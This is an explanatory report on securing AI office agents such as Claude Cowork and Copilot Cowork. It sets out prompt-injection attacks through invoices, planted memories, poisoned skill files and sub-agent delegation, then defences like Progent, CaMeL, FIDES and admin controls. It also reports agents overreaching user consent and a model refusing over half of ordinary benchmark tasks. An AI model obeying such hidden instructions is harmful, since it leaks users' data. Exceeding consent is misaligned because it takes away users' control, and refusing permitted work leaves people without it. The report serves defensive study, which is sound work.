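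This gives an attacker more time. Suppose hidden text in an October invoice gets the agent to remember that the supplier adds an agreed surcharge of £360. In November the agent finds £1,840 on the invoice and £1,480 in the accounts, and reports that they match after allowing for the surcharge. A filter that scans the November invoice won't catch the attack, because that invoice contains nothing suspicious.

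Johann Rehberger, who found the weakness behind Cowork's January file theft, demonstrated this kind of persistence in Microsoft 365 Copilot, though not in Copilot Cowork. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a document that looked like a biography of Albert Einstein. The user asked for a summary, got a normal one, and answered a question about whether it had helped. The answer triggered an instruction hidden in the document, which made Copilot save a new memory. From then on, whenever the user pasted a password into any conversation, Copilot displayed it in a way that also sent it to Rehberger's server.

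Reading one document once had created a lasting instruction. The failed assumption was that a memory saved just after the user has spoken reflects what the user wants. Microsoft reported the memory flaw fixed in December 2025, and in March 2026 it closed the route by which the data had left. Rehberger argues that a chatbot should only suggest a memory unless the user's own message clearly asks for one.

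He also objected, citing Microsoft's documentation from April 2026, that the company had turned memory on by default without logging changes to it. Microsoft had added logging by June. Its *Guarding AI memory* (2026) reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot records memory updates in the organisation's audit logs. Classifiers remove suspected injections before Copilot saves anything, and another check compares each explicit memory write with what the user intended. This second check has the same problem as Auto mode, because it must infer intent from a few words.

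Microsoft also recommends design principles that go further than these features, such as recording where each memory came from and rechecking it before use. Either step might catch the £360 surcharge, because a record of the source would show that the "agreement" came from the supplier's own invoice.

Companies are already trying to plant memories in AI assistants outside the laboratory. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports 50 different prompts from 31 companies, found over 60 days in links sent by email. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses seeking better publicity rather than thieves. Microsoft counted attempts and found that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

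A planted memory can survive the usual response to a break-in. Xakep's *Уязвимости в Microsoft Copilot позволяли извлекать данные из подключенных приложений* (2026) reports that the security company Varonis got Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, to save hidden instructions from web pages in its memory. Changing the password, ending all sessions and re-registering the device did not remove the entries. Users had to find and delete them by hand in the memory settings. Microsoft released full fixes for this and two related flaws on 18 August 2026. Deleting unfamiliar entries is still good advice, but an office manager who sees "Supplier 12 adds a surcharge" in a long list may well assume that she once mentioned it.

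### What a skill or plugin adds

A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts and reference material. The agent sees a short description and loads the rest when a task seems to need it. The agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so a model trained to ignore commands in outside content, such as an invoice, may be less likely to ignore those in a skill.

A plugin can add skills, connectors and sub-agents, and Anthropic warns that installing one can significantly expand what Claude can do. For example, a plugin for invoice work might add instructions for matching amounts, a connector to a payments service and a sub-agent that follows up with late suppliers, though the office manager may have wanted only the matching. Cowork saves the plugin to her account, so it also works in chat and Claude Code.

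Some plugins include a local MCP server, which runs outside the sandbox with the user's ordinary rights. Desktop operating systems usually give a program the rights of the account that started it. They have no record of why the user installed the server, even if it was only to query an accounts database.

Adding a skill to Copilot Cowork is even simpler, because the user only has to save a file. As of June 2026, she could have up to 50 custom skills, each a text file in a particular folder of her OneDrive, and Cowork looked for them automatically at the start of every conversation. An experimental Microsoft tool installs skills by writing files to that folder. Anyone who can write to her OneDrive can therefore give her agent standing instructions.

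### The poisoned skill at AltSecCON

*When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) recounts a talk at AltSecCON 2026 by a speaker from the security firm Altered Security. In the talk's example, a fictional finance chief has a skill that summarises the newsletters in her private Gmail every morning. The skill reaches Gmail through a connector from a plugin. An attacker tricks her into handing over a sign-in code, uses it to get into her OneDrive, and replaces the skill file with an altered version.

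The next time she runs the skill, she gets her newsletter summary as usual, but the agent also collects personal data from her Gmail and saves it in her OneDrive, where the attacker reads it. In the demonstration, the data included her home address, a card number and a password she shared with her father. The attacker never had access to her Gmail and got the data through the agent, which she had connected to Gmail for the newsletters.

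The attacker stole access separately and then changed the skill file directly, rather than using a hostile document to get the agent to rewrite it. Copilot Cowork can create files in OneDrive, so hidden text might conceivably get it to write a skill, but the demonstration didn't test that.

The agent was designed on the assumption that a file in the user's OneDrive reflects what the user wants. According to Heil, the agent reasoned that it was breaking no rule, since it was only saving the user's data to the user's storage. Ending the attacker's access to OneDrive would stop the theft but leave the altered skill in place, and anyone who gained access later could use it.

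The speaker said that the attack had worked for about two months and took a lot of trial and error to build. Heil reports no response from Microsoft and no official vulnerability number, only that Microsoft was extending its Enterprise Data Protection to Cowork. Microsoft's principle that text stored in memory should carry a record of its origin would have helped here. Such a record could show that a user wrote a skill file and an unfamiliar program later replaced it, which should at least prompt a question about the file.

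### Delegation to sub-agents

Claude can split a complex task among *sub-agents*, each of which handles one part and reports back. A sub-agent typically starts with its own context, which contains an instruction written by the main agent. That instruction appears where a user's request normally would, so to the sub-agent it looks like it came from the user.

A user's limits can get lost when the main agent delegates work to sub-agents. Suppose the office manager writes, "Compare the invoices with the accounts and don't change anything." The main agent divides the 38 suppliers among four sub-agents and tells one of them to "resolve the differences for suppliers 10 to 19". That sub-agent might follow its instruction by changing £1,480 to £1,840, because the instruction left out the manager's ban on changes.

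In tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code overreached far more often when the prompt didn't state what the user consented to. An instruction to a sub-agent that omits "don't change anything" leaves out the same kind of statement, though the tests weren't about sub-agents.

An automated check can make the same mistake if it is given only the sub-agent's text, because "resolve the differences" appears to authorise the change. It would need the office manager's original message to judge properly. Context can also be lost when a sub-agent reports back. If hidden text in an invoice has misled the sub-agent, the main agent may receive only a summary that doesn't show where its claims came from. The Hacker News reported that Håkon Måløy's experiment with Word documents had a similar gap, which he argues makes manipulation harder to trace.

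Anthropic's introductory help page for Cowork mentions sub-agents working in parallel but doesn't explain which permissions they inherit, or whether the main agent can give one of them fewer tools. Microsoft states that Copilot Cowork inherits the user's permissions. That keeps it from exceeding the user's own access, but it doesn't restrict a sub-agent to, say, ten suppliers' entries.

If the office manager blocks a tool in Claude's connector settings, it should stay blocked whichever agent calls it, because the setting applies to the tool. Blocking the accounting connector's write tools is therefore safer than relying on an instruction that the main agent may not pass on to its sub-agents.

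### Expiry, re-approval, scanning and review

The simplest remedy is for access to expire automatically, as it does with Copilot Cowork's "Don't ask again" option. This suits jobs where the user is present. A scheduled task needs either access that lasts between runs or new access for each run, which short-lived tokens tied to one task could in principle provide. For now, Anthropic tells users to pause or delete schedules they no longer need, which relies on them remembering to do so.

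Asking for approval again after a change is more precise, as long as the software detects the right change. Copilot's connectors require new approval when a publisher alters a write tool. That rule doesn't apply when a guest joins a channel, or when someone adds a payroll file to an attached folder or edits a skill.

Enterprise organisations can have Anthropic scan skills and plugins for malicious content at installation. A similar scan in Microsoft's product might have caught the skill in PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork, although most of that skill was harmless text. A scan at installation can't catch a file that an attacker replaces later. Heil recommends watching the skills folder for changes and treating skills like program code, with an owner and a review for each change. A reviewer would still have to recognise that a request to save some extra details to the user's own storage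 was hostile.

Users can also review a schedule's past runs on Cowork's "Scheduled" page. Checking the results regularly, as Anthropic suggests, would reveal a wrong total or a missing supplier, but only after the summary had gone out. It wouldn't have helped the finance chief much, because her newsletter summary was fine. She would also have had to examine the steps and the saved files. For the invoice job, with 114 reads and one message each Monday, that would mean checking almost 6,000 calls a year.

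## Designs that tie permission to the task and to the data

The office manager's tool settings stay the same from one job to the next. Researchers have designed permissions that change with the job, or that depend on the details of a tool call and where its data came from. Most of them want to stop prompt injection, so they usually test their designs on *AgentDojo*, the benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks.

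### A policy for each task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. It applies a *policy*, a list of rules that each name a tool and set conditions on the inputs of a call. It refuses any call that no rule allows. For the invoice job, one rule could be:

```
allow post_message when channel == "purchasing"
```

Ordinary software checks each call against the rules, so hidden text in an invoice can't change what it allows. It blocks messages to any other channel, and it blocks all outgoing email because no rule allows sending it. Another rule could limit mail searches to the 38 suppliers' addresses, which is far narrower than any Gmail scope.

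Few office managers would write such rules for every request. In Progent, a language model writes them from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. The office manager's request doesn't name the suppliers, so the first rules might have to allow any mail search. Once the agent has read the invoices, the model can propose narrower ones.

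An attacker could try to exploit these changes, so Progent checks each one with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. The solver tests whether the new policy would allow any call that the current one refuses. If not, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise, someone has to approve it. Hidden text might still lead the model to propose a rule allowing emails that the current policy blocks, but the rule can't take effect until someone approves it.

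With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, attacks in the *AgentDojo* benchmark succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion in these tests to imitate a careless user. The solver's verdict therefore blocked no expansions, and the low rates depended on the policy-writing model not being misled by the same text as the agent. Keeping the first policy unchanged for the whole task gave a rate of 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from rules based on the user's request alone. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Participants in Yan's study approved 40% of the unrequested actions they saw, which suggests that ordinary users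 would do worse.

They would at least see fewer prompts. On *AgentDojo*, 6% of the policy changes needed approval. At that rate, a model that proposed a change after each of the invoice job's 114 reads would trigger about seven prompts, compared with 77 in Claude's Manual mode.

A policy written by a model can contain the model's mistakes. If the office manager writes "Sort out the invoices that don't match", the model has to decide whether she meant the agent to change the accounts, which is the kind of question that Auto mode's check most often got wrong. In this design, the model decides before reading any supplier's text, and she can read the resulting policy. If she doesn't, a mistake in it may apply for the whole task.

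Manually written policies are error-prone too, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which also warns that Progent's updates may loosen the rules when a tool returns an attacker's text. The solver can prevent this loosening only if someone is prepared to refuse an expansion of permissions.

Progent also can't stop harm that stays within the rules. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets an agent to favour one product among several valid options. In the invoice job, the rule for the Slack channel would let the agent post a supplier's confidential discount there, because the rule restricts where the message goes but not where its contents came from.

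### Following data from one tool to the next

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that records which messages and tool results may have influenced each later action. Its rules use Datalog, a language for querying databases. One of them reads:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

This rule blocks any action that sends something outside and depends on both untrusted content and sensitive data. These conditions closely match Willison's lethal trifecta, and software can enforce the rule. Dependence carries over from step to step, so text copied from an invoice into a draft, and then into an email, still counts as untrusted.

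This rule is too strict for the invoice job. The summary depends on the suppliers' invoices and the company's accounts, so if the Slack channel has a guest and counts as external, FORGE would block the message the office manager asked for. Somebody would have to write an exception, perhaps one that requires her approval. Palumbo and colleagues report that on *AgentDojo*, FORGE stopped attacks about as well as a standard form of data-flow control and completed substantially more tasks. Their guarantee assumes that the policy matches what the user intends.

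### CaMeL: a plan fixed in advance

In an ordinary agent, the model that reads an invoice also chooses the next tool call. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting these jobs between two models. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and plans the work, but never sees untrusted content. A *quarantined* model reads that content and has no tools.

Google DeepMind researchers identified a gap in that split in their 2025 paper on CaMeL. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob a document, using an address found in some meeting notes. An attacker's text in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

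CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a check on the data. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A plan for the invoices, leaving out the order confirmations, might look like this:

```
results = []
for file in list_folder("Invoices"):
    invoice = quarantined_model("Find supplier and total", read_file(file))
    entry = find_entry(invoice.supplier)
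    results.append([invoice.supplier, invoice.total, entry.total])
post_message("purchasing", results)
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Values computed from others inherit their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. For example, the policy might allow an email to go out automatically to an address the user trusts but require approval if the address came from the notes.

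CaMeL protects the agent's choice of actions much better than the accuracy of the data it extracts. Hidden text in the twelfth invoice can't make this plan send an email, because the plan has no step that sends one. The text can still make the quarantined model report a total of £1,480 when the invoice total is £1,840, and the summary would then show a match.

According to Willison, DeepMind's paper claims that its design effectively solves *AgentDojo* but not prompt injection, because users have to specify and maintain the policies. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and admits he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's permission system, so an office manager is unlikely to do better without good defaults.

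*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests CaMeL with five newer models in systems where a main agent delegates to sub-agents. One of the researchers also worked on the original CaMeL. The tests used no data policies, so the results measure the effect of the fixed plan alone. On a version of *AgentDojo* adapted for several agents, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, however, it lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

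*AgentDojo* is becoming a poor test of what a design like CaMeL adds to a current model. In the same data, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 without CaMeL, but none succeeded against GPT-5.5, so the benchmark could not show any security benefit from adding CaMeL to the newer model. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks do succeed against every leading model. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks with no attack present, which they suspect is a reaction to the benchmark itself.

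The study's main finding is that delegation can cause an agent to treat untrusted data as a trusted instruction. In one test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. All three agents ran CaMeL. The main agent handled the database text as data, but then pasted it into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that whole request as coming from the user, so its planning model treated the attacker's text as trusted and added the email to its plan.

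Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by giving each sub-agent separate channels for instructions and data. An interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions. With this design, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, but completion of maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 points. Cowork also uses sub-agents, so an equivalent defence there would have to cover the messages between them.

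The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking every dependency correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work showing that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some, leaving a value tagged as trusted even though untrusted data determined it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes the use of Python because features such as dynamic typing make it hard to prove where information can flow.

### FIDES: labels that limit the next call

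*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible design from researchers at Microsoft. FIDES lets the agent choose its next step after each result, as ordinary agents do, but restricts the choice according to what the agent has read.

Every piece of data has an *integrity* label, trusted or untrusted, and a *confidentiality* label, which can list the people allowed to read it. Combined data is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people allowed to read every part may read the whole.

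When a tool returns an untrusted invoice, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing the text, so its context stays trusted. If the model reads the text, its context becomes untrusted, and the policy then blocks calls with serious consequences, such as a bank payment.

The agent can also ask a second model, which has no tools, a question about the hidden text and restrict the answer to a fixed format. For the invoices, the question could be "Does this total equal £1,480?", with only yes or no allowed. A policy may let the agent act on such an answer because a yes or no can't contain an instruction, though an attacker can still make the answer wrong.

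The confidentiality labels address the composition problem directly. If a supplier's discount is readable only by the finance team, a message that includes it can't go to a channel with a guest. But the labels can block harmless work. In their tests, Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. Suppose each of the 38 order confirmations went from one supplier to the office manager. Each supplier may read only its own emails, so only the office manager may read all 38 or a summary based on them. The agent couldn't post that summary to her team unless someone made an exception for the amounts.

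The table shows the share of ordinary *AgentDojo* tasks completed with GPT-4o and the number of successful attacks, not counting cases that Costa and colleagues removed because the benchmark had scored them wrongly. Their tests left out the fixed-format answers.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
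| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack, with or without FIDES's hidden variables, which help the agent complete more tasks under those checks. Even with these variables, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 84% for the ordinary, unprotected agent. Using a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Without policy checks, FIDES with o1 came within 6.3 points of the ordinary agent overall. Both models are old by now, so the gap may well be smaller today.

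Labels show who could have influenced an action, but not whether the action makes sense. One banking task asked the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious payment. FIDES judged a payment suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without opening the payment's description, which was hidden as untrusted. It broke no rule, and the benchmark counted the task as completed. An agent that misreads the office manager's request and makes mistaken corrections to the accounts could also pass every label check, because the request is trusted.

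### Jobs that nobody can plan in advance

Many of FIDES's failures in the banking setting were by design. The tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker wants an agent to do. A design that forbids this cannot complete the task unless somebody first decides that the file is trustworthy.

Most of CaMeL's failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests had a similar cause. The need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned a result, and the plan didn't include that step. In other cases, a sub-agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a nearby date or machine instead, and the plan continued unchanged. In the invoice job, that could mean comparing October's invoice with September's order confirmation.

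The privileged model can include branches in its plan, such as "If the totals differ, look for a credit note." *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that planning in one go can work even for agents that operate a computer's screen, provided the plan includes checks on what the screen shows. It names dependence on data as the main limit, because a vague task makes the planner prepare for exponentially more cases. More branches also give an attacker more options. A supplier's text can't add a branch, but it might steer the agent into the one that marks a difference as explained.

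A longer plan also has more places to go wrong, and CaMeL checks each call only when it is about to run. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It maps the paths the plan could take and checks them against rules that cover an entire run, such as "post nothing until the accounts have been checked". If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the plan. The map allows a loop to run any number of times, so *CaMeLoT* may reject some safe plans.

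The more general solution is to restrict what the agent can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) recommends an academic paper that describes patterns for agents that "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". Much of the invoice job fits such a pattern, since the agent opens the same kinds of records for each supplier, but explaining the invoice that doesn't match fits poorly. An agent with a fixed plan could report the mismatch and stop. The office manager could then ask for an explanation in a new request, which would have its own plan.

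### Tokens for one task

All of these designs enforce the limit on the agent's side. A service could also enforce it if the token it receives covered only the current task. In the invoice example, the accounting service would issue a token that allows lookups of 38 entries and expires in an hour.

Hagverdiyev (2026) tested this idea in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*. After a model had read an attacker's text and chosen its next call, he sent that same call to the service with different kinds of token, so any difference in the outcome came from the token. The test covered 128 scenarios with files, calendars, mail and payments, and used five small models running on a local machine.

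With a broad token, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the valid calls caused harm, depending on the model. With a token limited to the task's actions and resources, none did. The models were fooled just as often, but the service refused the harmful calls and allowed every permitted one. After a refusal, the models continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, though the test didn't check whether they finished the job correctly.

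Hagverdiyev wrote the limits for each scenario himself, so the test shows that correct limits work, but not who would write them for an office manager's unplanned requests. Two stricter variants did no better than the simple task token. One used DPoP, which ties a token to a secret key so that a thief can't use the token alone. DPoP doesn't help when the agent holding the key makes the harmful call.

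*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes deriving the limits from the user's request, including values such as an account number and an amount. This design also has trouble with requests like "read file X and follow the instructions", because the permitted values aren't in the request. Either the agent works out those values before it submits the task to the services, or the user gets an authorisation dialog partway through.

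### Standards and enterprise-managed authorisation

Some of the standards needed for narrower tokens are already several years old. In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, released Token Exchange. It lets a token identify both the user and the program acting for her, so a service could distinguish an agent's requests from the user's own. Rich Authorization Requests, from 2023, lets a program request permission for one specific operation, such as a payment of a stated amount to a stated account, while an ordinary scope might cover all payments. DPoP became a standard the same year. These standards help only with services that support them.

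Work specific to agents is less settled. In February 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, asked for comments on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation. The paper proposes a project and sets no requirements.

*Enterprise-managed authorisation* has gone further, and Anthropic offers it for Claude's connectors. According to an Anthropic course for administrators, the employer, rather than each employee, grants access through its identity provider, the system that manages sign-ins. Everyone the employer has included gets the connector automatically at their first login, with permissions based on their existing groups and roles. This works only if the connector's provider supports it. The MCP project publishes the underlying specification, which builds on an IETF document that was still a draft in early 2026.

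This gives a company better control over who has a connector, but it doesn't tie access to a task. If the office manager's group has full access to the accounts, Claude may get it too, for the invoice job and every later one. She also no longer sees the consent screen, where she might have questioned whether she wanted the connector.

### What has reached the products

Enterprise-managed authorisation is in use with Claude, but the evidence for Progent, CaMeL and FIDES comes from benchmarks and developer tools. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangChain, which programmers use to build agents, and to the agent product OpenHands. FIDES comes from Microsoft and CaMeL from Google DeepMind, but this doesn't show that Copilot Cowork or Gemini Spark works this way, and customers have no good basis for assuming so without documentation from the maker.

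These products use simpler versions of the same ideas. Claude's web fetch tool limits which addresses it accepts based on where they came from, and the list of websites a user approves in Claude in Chrome's manual mode resembles a plan fixed in advance. In Copilot Cowork, some new files inherit sensitivity labels from their source data. Each of these controls covers only one tool or one kind of content.

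## What organisations can restrict, record and answer for

Until designs such as CaMeL reach office products, the office manager's employer has to rely on the settings the makers provide. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* announced role-based controls after early customers, who wanted to extend Cowork to more teams, asked who should get access and how to see what each team was doing with it.

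### How the settings combine

On Claude's Enterprise plan, access to a feature such as Cowork or web search depends on four layers: Anthropic's contract with the company, the organisation's setting, the user's role and the user's own setting. According to Anthropic, the most restrictive layer applies. If an owner turns off web search for the organisation, it stays off for every role.

A *role* is a set of permissions that an administrator assigns to groups of staff. For a connector tool, both the role and the organisation's policy can be "Blocked", "Needs approval" or "Always allow", from strictest to loosest. The loosest setting that the office manager can choose for herself is:

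```
ceiling = stricter of (organisation's policy, loosest of her roles)
```

Someone who belongs to two groups can use any tool that either group's role allows, unless the organisation's policy blocks it. Suppose the finance group's role blocks the tool that changes accounting entries. If an office manager in that group joins a second group for a software trial, and the second group's role allows every tool, she can now change accounting entries. An administrator who wants a firm ban therefore has to set it for the whole organisation. For spending, the lower of the two groups' limits applies, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide*, so joining a second group can reduce how much she can spend.

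These roles affect only people whose account type is "Custom". If the office manager's account still has the ordinary "User" type, the finance role doesn't restrict her. Anyone with permission to manage identity and access can also edit their own role, so Anthropic advises companies to give that permission only to trusted administrators.

In Cowork, write tools also depend on a separate organisation setting, *Allow "Always allow" for connector tools*, which is off by default and which no role can override. While it is off, the office manager has to approve Slack's posting tool in each task, even if she, her role and the organisation's policy all have it on "Always allow" and the formula would otherwise let Claude post without asking.

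The default deals with one problem of old permissions, since each new task gives her another chance to remember that a supplier's employee has joined the channel. But her approval covers the whole task, so a second message in the same task may go out without another prompt. Anthropic's description of the setting doesn't mention modes. In Auto mode, a tool that needs approval normally runs unless the automated check flags it, so an administrator who wants a person to approve every write should test the setting in Auto mode or remove that mode.

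### What an administrator can limit

The table lists the main controls for Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans in late November and early December 2026, based on Anthropic's administrator pages.

| Part of the product | Default | Central control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork itself | On, except in organisations that have enabled HIPAA | Off for everyone, or by role on Enterprise | – |
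| Cloud sessions | On for Team, off for Enterprise | On or off; also by role on Enterprise | With cloud sessions off, tasks run on members' computers |
| Built-in browser | On, except with HIPAA | On or off | Claude in Chrome has its own switch |
| Connectors | Members can use those an owner has added | A limit for each tool; also by role on Enterprise | Connectors that members run on their own computers |
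| Plugins | Included with Cowork | Make a plugin required, optional or hidden | No separate switch for plugins within Cowork |
| Auto mode | Available | Remove it, or start new tasks in Manual | If it stays available, members can switch to it during a task |
| Computer use | Off until an owner turns it on | On or off; also by role on Enterprise | – |
| Projects | Available to all Cowork users | None | Members can create projects with their own instructions and memory |

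Anthropic enforces the connector limits on its own servers. The gap for local connectors exists because a call to a program on the office manager's laptop doesn't pass through the part of the system that checks her role. For ordinary connectors, Claude denies access if it can't load the permissions, the default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

Folders are harder to control centrally. An Enterprise role can remove "Computer access", which stops scheduled tasks and web or phone sessions from reaching files on the member's computer. It doesn't affect sessions the member runs from the desktop app on that computer. Administrators of the third-party edition can restrict which folders people attach, but Anthropic's administrator pages list no such control for the standard app.

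A role can also gain features without anybody editing it. If an administrator chooses "All capabilities", the role includes computer use and gains each new feature at launch, including features still in beta. Choosing features one by one takes longer, but the role then includes only those the administrator approved.

An administrator can block a connector's write and delete tools, leaving a group with read access only. According to Anthropic's course for administrators, the office manager still has to connect her own account unless the company uses enterprise-managed authorisation.

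Administrators decide whether to turn on Copilot Cowork. They can block plugins and individual connector tools, and keep a SharePoint site out of Copilot's search. Heil found no documented way for administrators to remove "Always allow" for connector tools, so Anthropic gives employers more control on that point.

Data loss prevention was still pending when Copilot Cowork became generally available on 16 June, and has since shipped in part. A Microsoft page from June listed it among the functions but didn't explain it. According to Heil, by November it covered prompts and labelled files, among other things, but not the contents of files uploaded to a prompt. So if the office manager uploads invoices from her laptop, the scan will miss any bank details in them.

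### What the makers record

Companies can get two main kinds of record from Claude Cowork. The *Compliance API* lets a company's software retrieve records of what people did in Claude, including Cowork sessions. Owners can also stream events to their own security software through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data. These events include tool calls, file access and people's decisions on approval prompts. Anthropic says the stream doesn't replace audit logging for compliance purposes.

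Control over a session's history depends on where the session ran. Anthropic saves cloud sessions and their files to the member's Claude account. In a local session, Cowork keeps the conversation on the member's computer, outside Anthropic's standard retention rules. As of late November, Enterprise administrators could retrieve these local conversations through the Compliance API but couldn't delete them centrally. A company that promises to erase a supplier's data after a year would therefore have to delete it from local conversations on each computer.

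Anthropic captures local sessions for organisations that have enabled HIPAA and turned on the Compliance API. These organisations can retrieve the sessions through the API, but only from the most recent 30 days, or fewer if they keep data for less time. If someone noticed in December that an invoice summary from October was wrong, the record of that session would no longer be available through the API.

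Microsoft's audit log records prompts and responses in Copilot Cowork and can include the Microsoft 365 service involved, the files Cowork accessed and their sensitivity labels. Microsoft stores the text of prompts and responses in the user's mailbox, where investigators can search it with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for finding evidence in legal cases. They can also search scheduled prompts, the conversation from each scheduled run, the files Cowork created and any uploaded files that Microsoft still holds.

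As of June 2026, Microsoft's activity explorer showed Cowork interactions, but its dashboard for apps and agents and its AI observability page did not. An administrator who checked only those two pages might conclude that nobody was using Cowork.

### Telling the agent from the user, and following the data

If a supplier complained that its confidential discount had appeared in the team's Slack channel, an investigator would want to know who posted it and where the text came from.

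The makers' own records answer much of the first question. Microsoft logs one event when Cowork creates a file in OneDrive for a user and another when a user uploads a file to Cowork. Its list of typical events has no separate entry for an email or Teams message that Cowork sends, although the conversation should show that it sent one. Anthropic's event stream includes the tool call and any decision the office manager made at a prompt, so it can show that she clicked "Allow" but not that she read the message.

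Records at the outside service are less reliable. Slack or the accounting service could use the OAuth token to log a connector's request as coming from Claude, but a website can normally record only the user's login and computer, even when the user directs the task from a phone. If Claude changed a delivery address in a supplier's portal, the portal's log would probably show the office manager's account and laptop, and only Claude's own records could show that she hadn't made the change herself.

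Finding the source of the discount would require reading the session's text. The event stream should show 38 accounting lookups followed by one Slack message, and the investigator could match these to the other services' logs by time. But the discount could still have come from any of the 38 entries, or from an email that quoted it. Microsoft's list of accessed files also narrows the search, but it doesn't link a sentence in the response to a particular file, and Microsoft describes the list only for files stored in Microsoft 365.

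FORGE keeps a record of which tool results may have influenced each later action. Neither company describes a similar record. Without one, anyone investigating an incident across services has to reconstruct the sequence by hand, and needs every service to have kept its part of the record.

### The French bulletin of 13 April 2026

CERT-FR, the incident response centre of France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, called for a ban on autonomous personal assistants on workstations until the product is stable and proven. MacSouverain's *Ton agent IA a les clés de ta maison* (2026) quotes its bulletin of 13 April as stating that their use "doit être proscrit" (must be prohibited) "en l'état" (as things stand). The bulletin names Claude Cowork and OpenClaw, an agent that users can direct from messaging apps. Copilot Cowork was still in early access that month, so readers can infer little about its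 safety from its absence.

The main technical reason, according to Clubic's *OpenClaw sur votre PC*, is that plugins load while the agent is running and have the same rights as the application that hosts them. A malicious plugin could therefore reach the user's mail, calendar, files and business applications. CERT-FR also listed leaked credentials, excessive access to office applications, accidental deletion and prompt injection. LeMagIT's *Les risques de l'IA agentique autonome vus par l'Anssi* adds that the uncontrolled spread of such tools makes their actions hard to trace.

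The point about plugins applies to Cowork's local MCP servers, which run with the user's rights. It applies less well to the code Claude writes, since Cowork already ran that code in a virtual machine in April. The SharedRoot demonstration in July gave some support to CERT-FR's caution about how well proven that protection was. The later move to cloud sessions reduces only the risk to the workstation.

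CERT-FR set conditions for organisations that wanted to test the products anyway. Their heads of IT and security had to approve the test in advance and accept the remaining risk, and the test needed explicit authorisation rules, approval before execution and a sandbox. LeMagIT reports that a person must approve every action with side effects and that the sandbox must have no access to sensitive data. A company that applied these conditions to Cowork today would have to remove Auto mode. If it considered its invoices sensitive, it would also have to test the invoice job with made-up ones.

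There is no clear sign that CERT-FR has revised the bulletin. On 18 October, MacSouverain still treated the advice as current, but stressed that it was an opinion given at a particular time, not a permanent ban. On 30 October, the agency published ANSSI's *Sécuriser un système IA agentique*, a short guide to securing agentic systems, mainly for security professionals. The guide suggests that the agency doesn't reject such systems in principle, but it doesn't withdraw the April advice about two named products.

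### Who answers for what the agent does

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, tells its users that they are "still fully accountable" for all their "digital (and physical) actions", even if an AI agent carries them out. It also advises them to minimise the range of actions open to an agent, and to talk to their line managers before granting capabilities that might affect systems such as accelerators or detectors.

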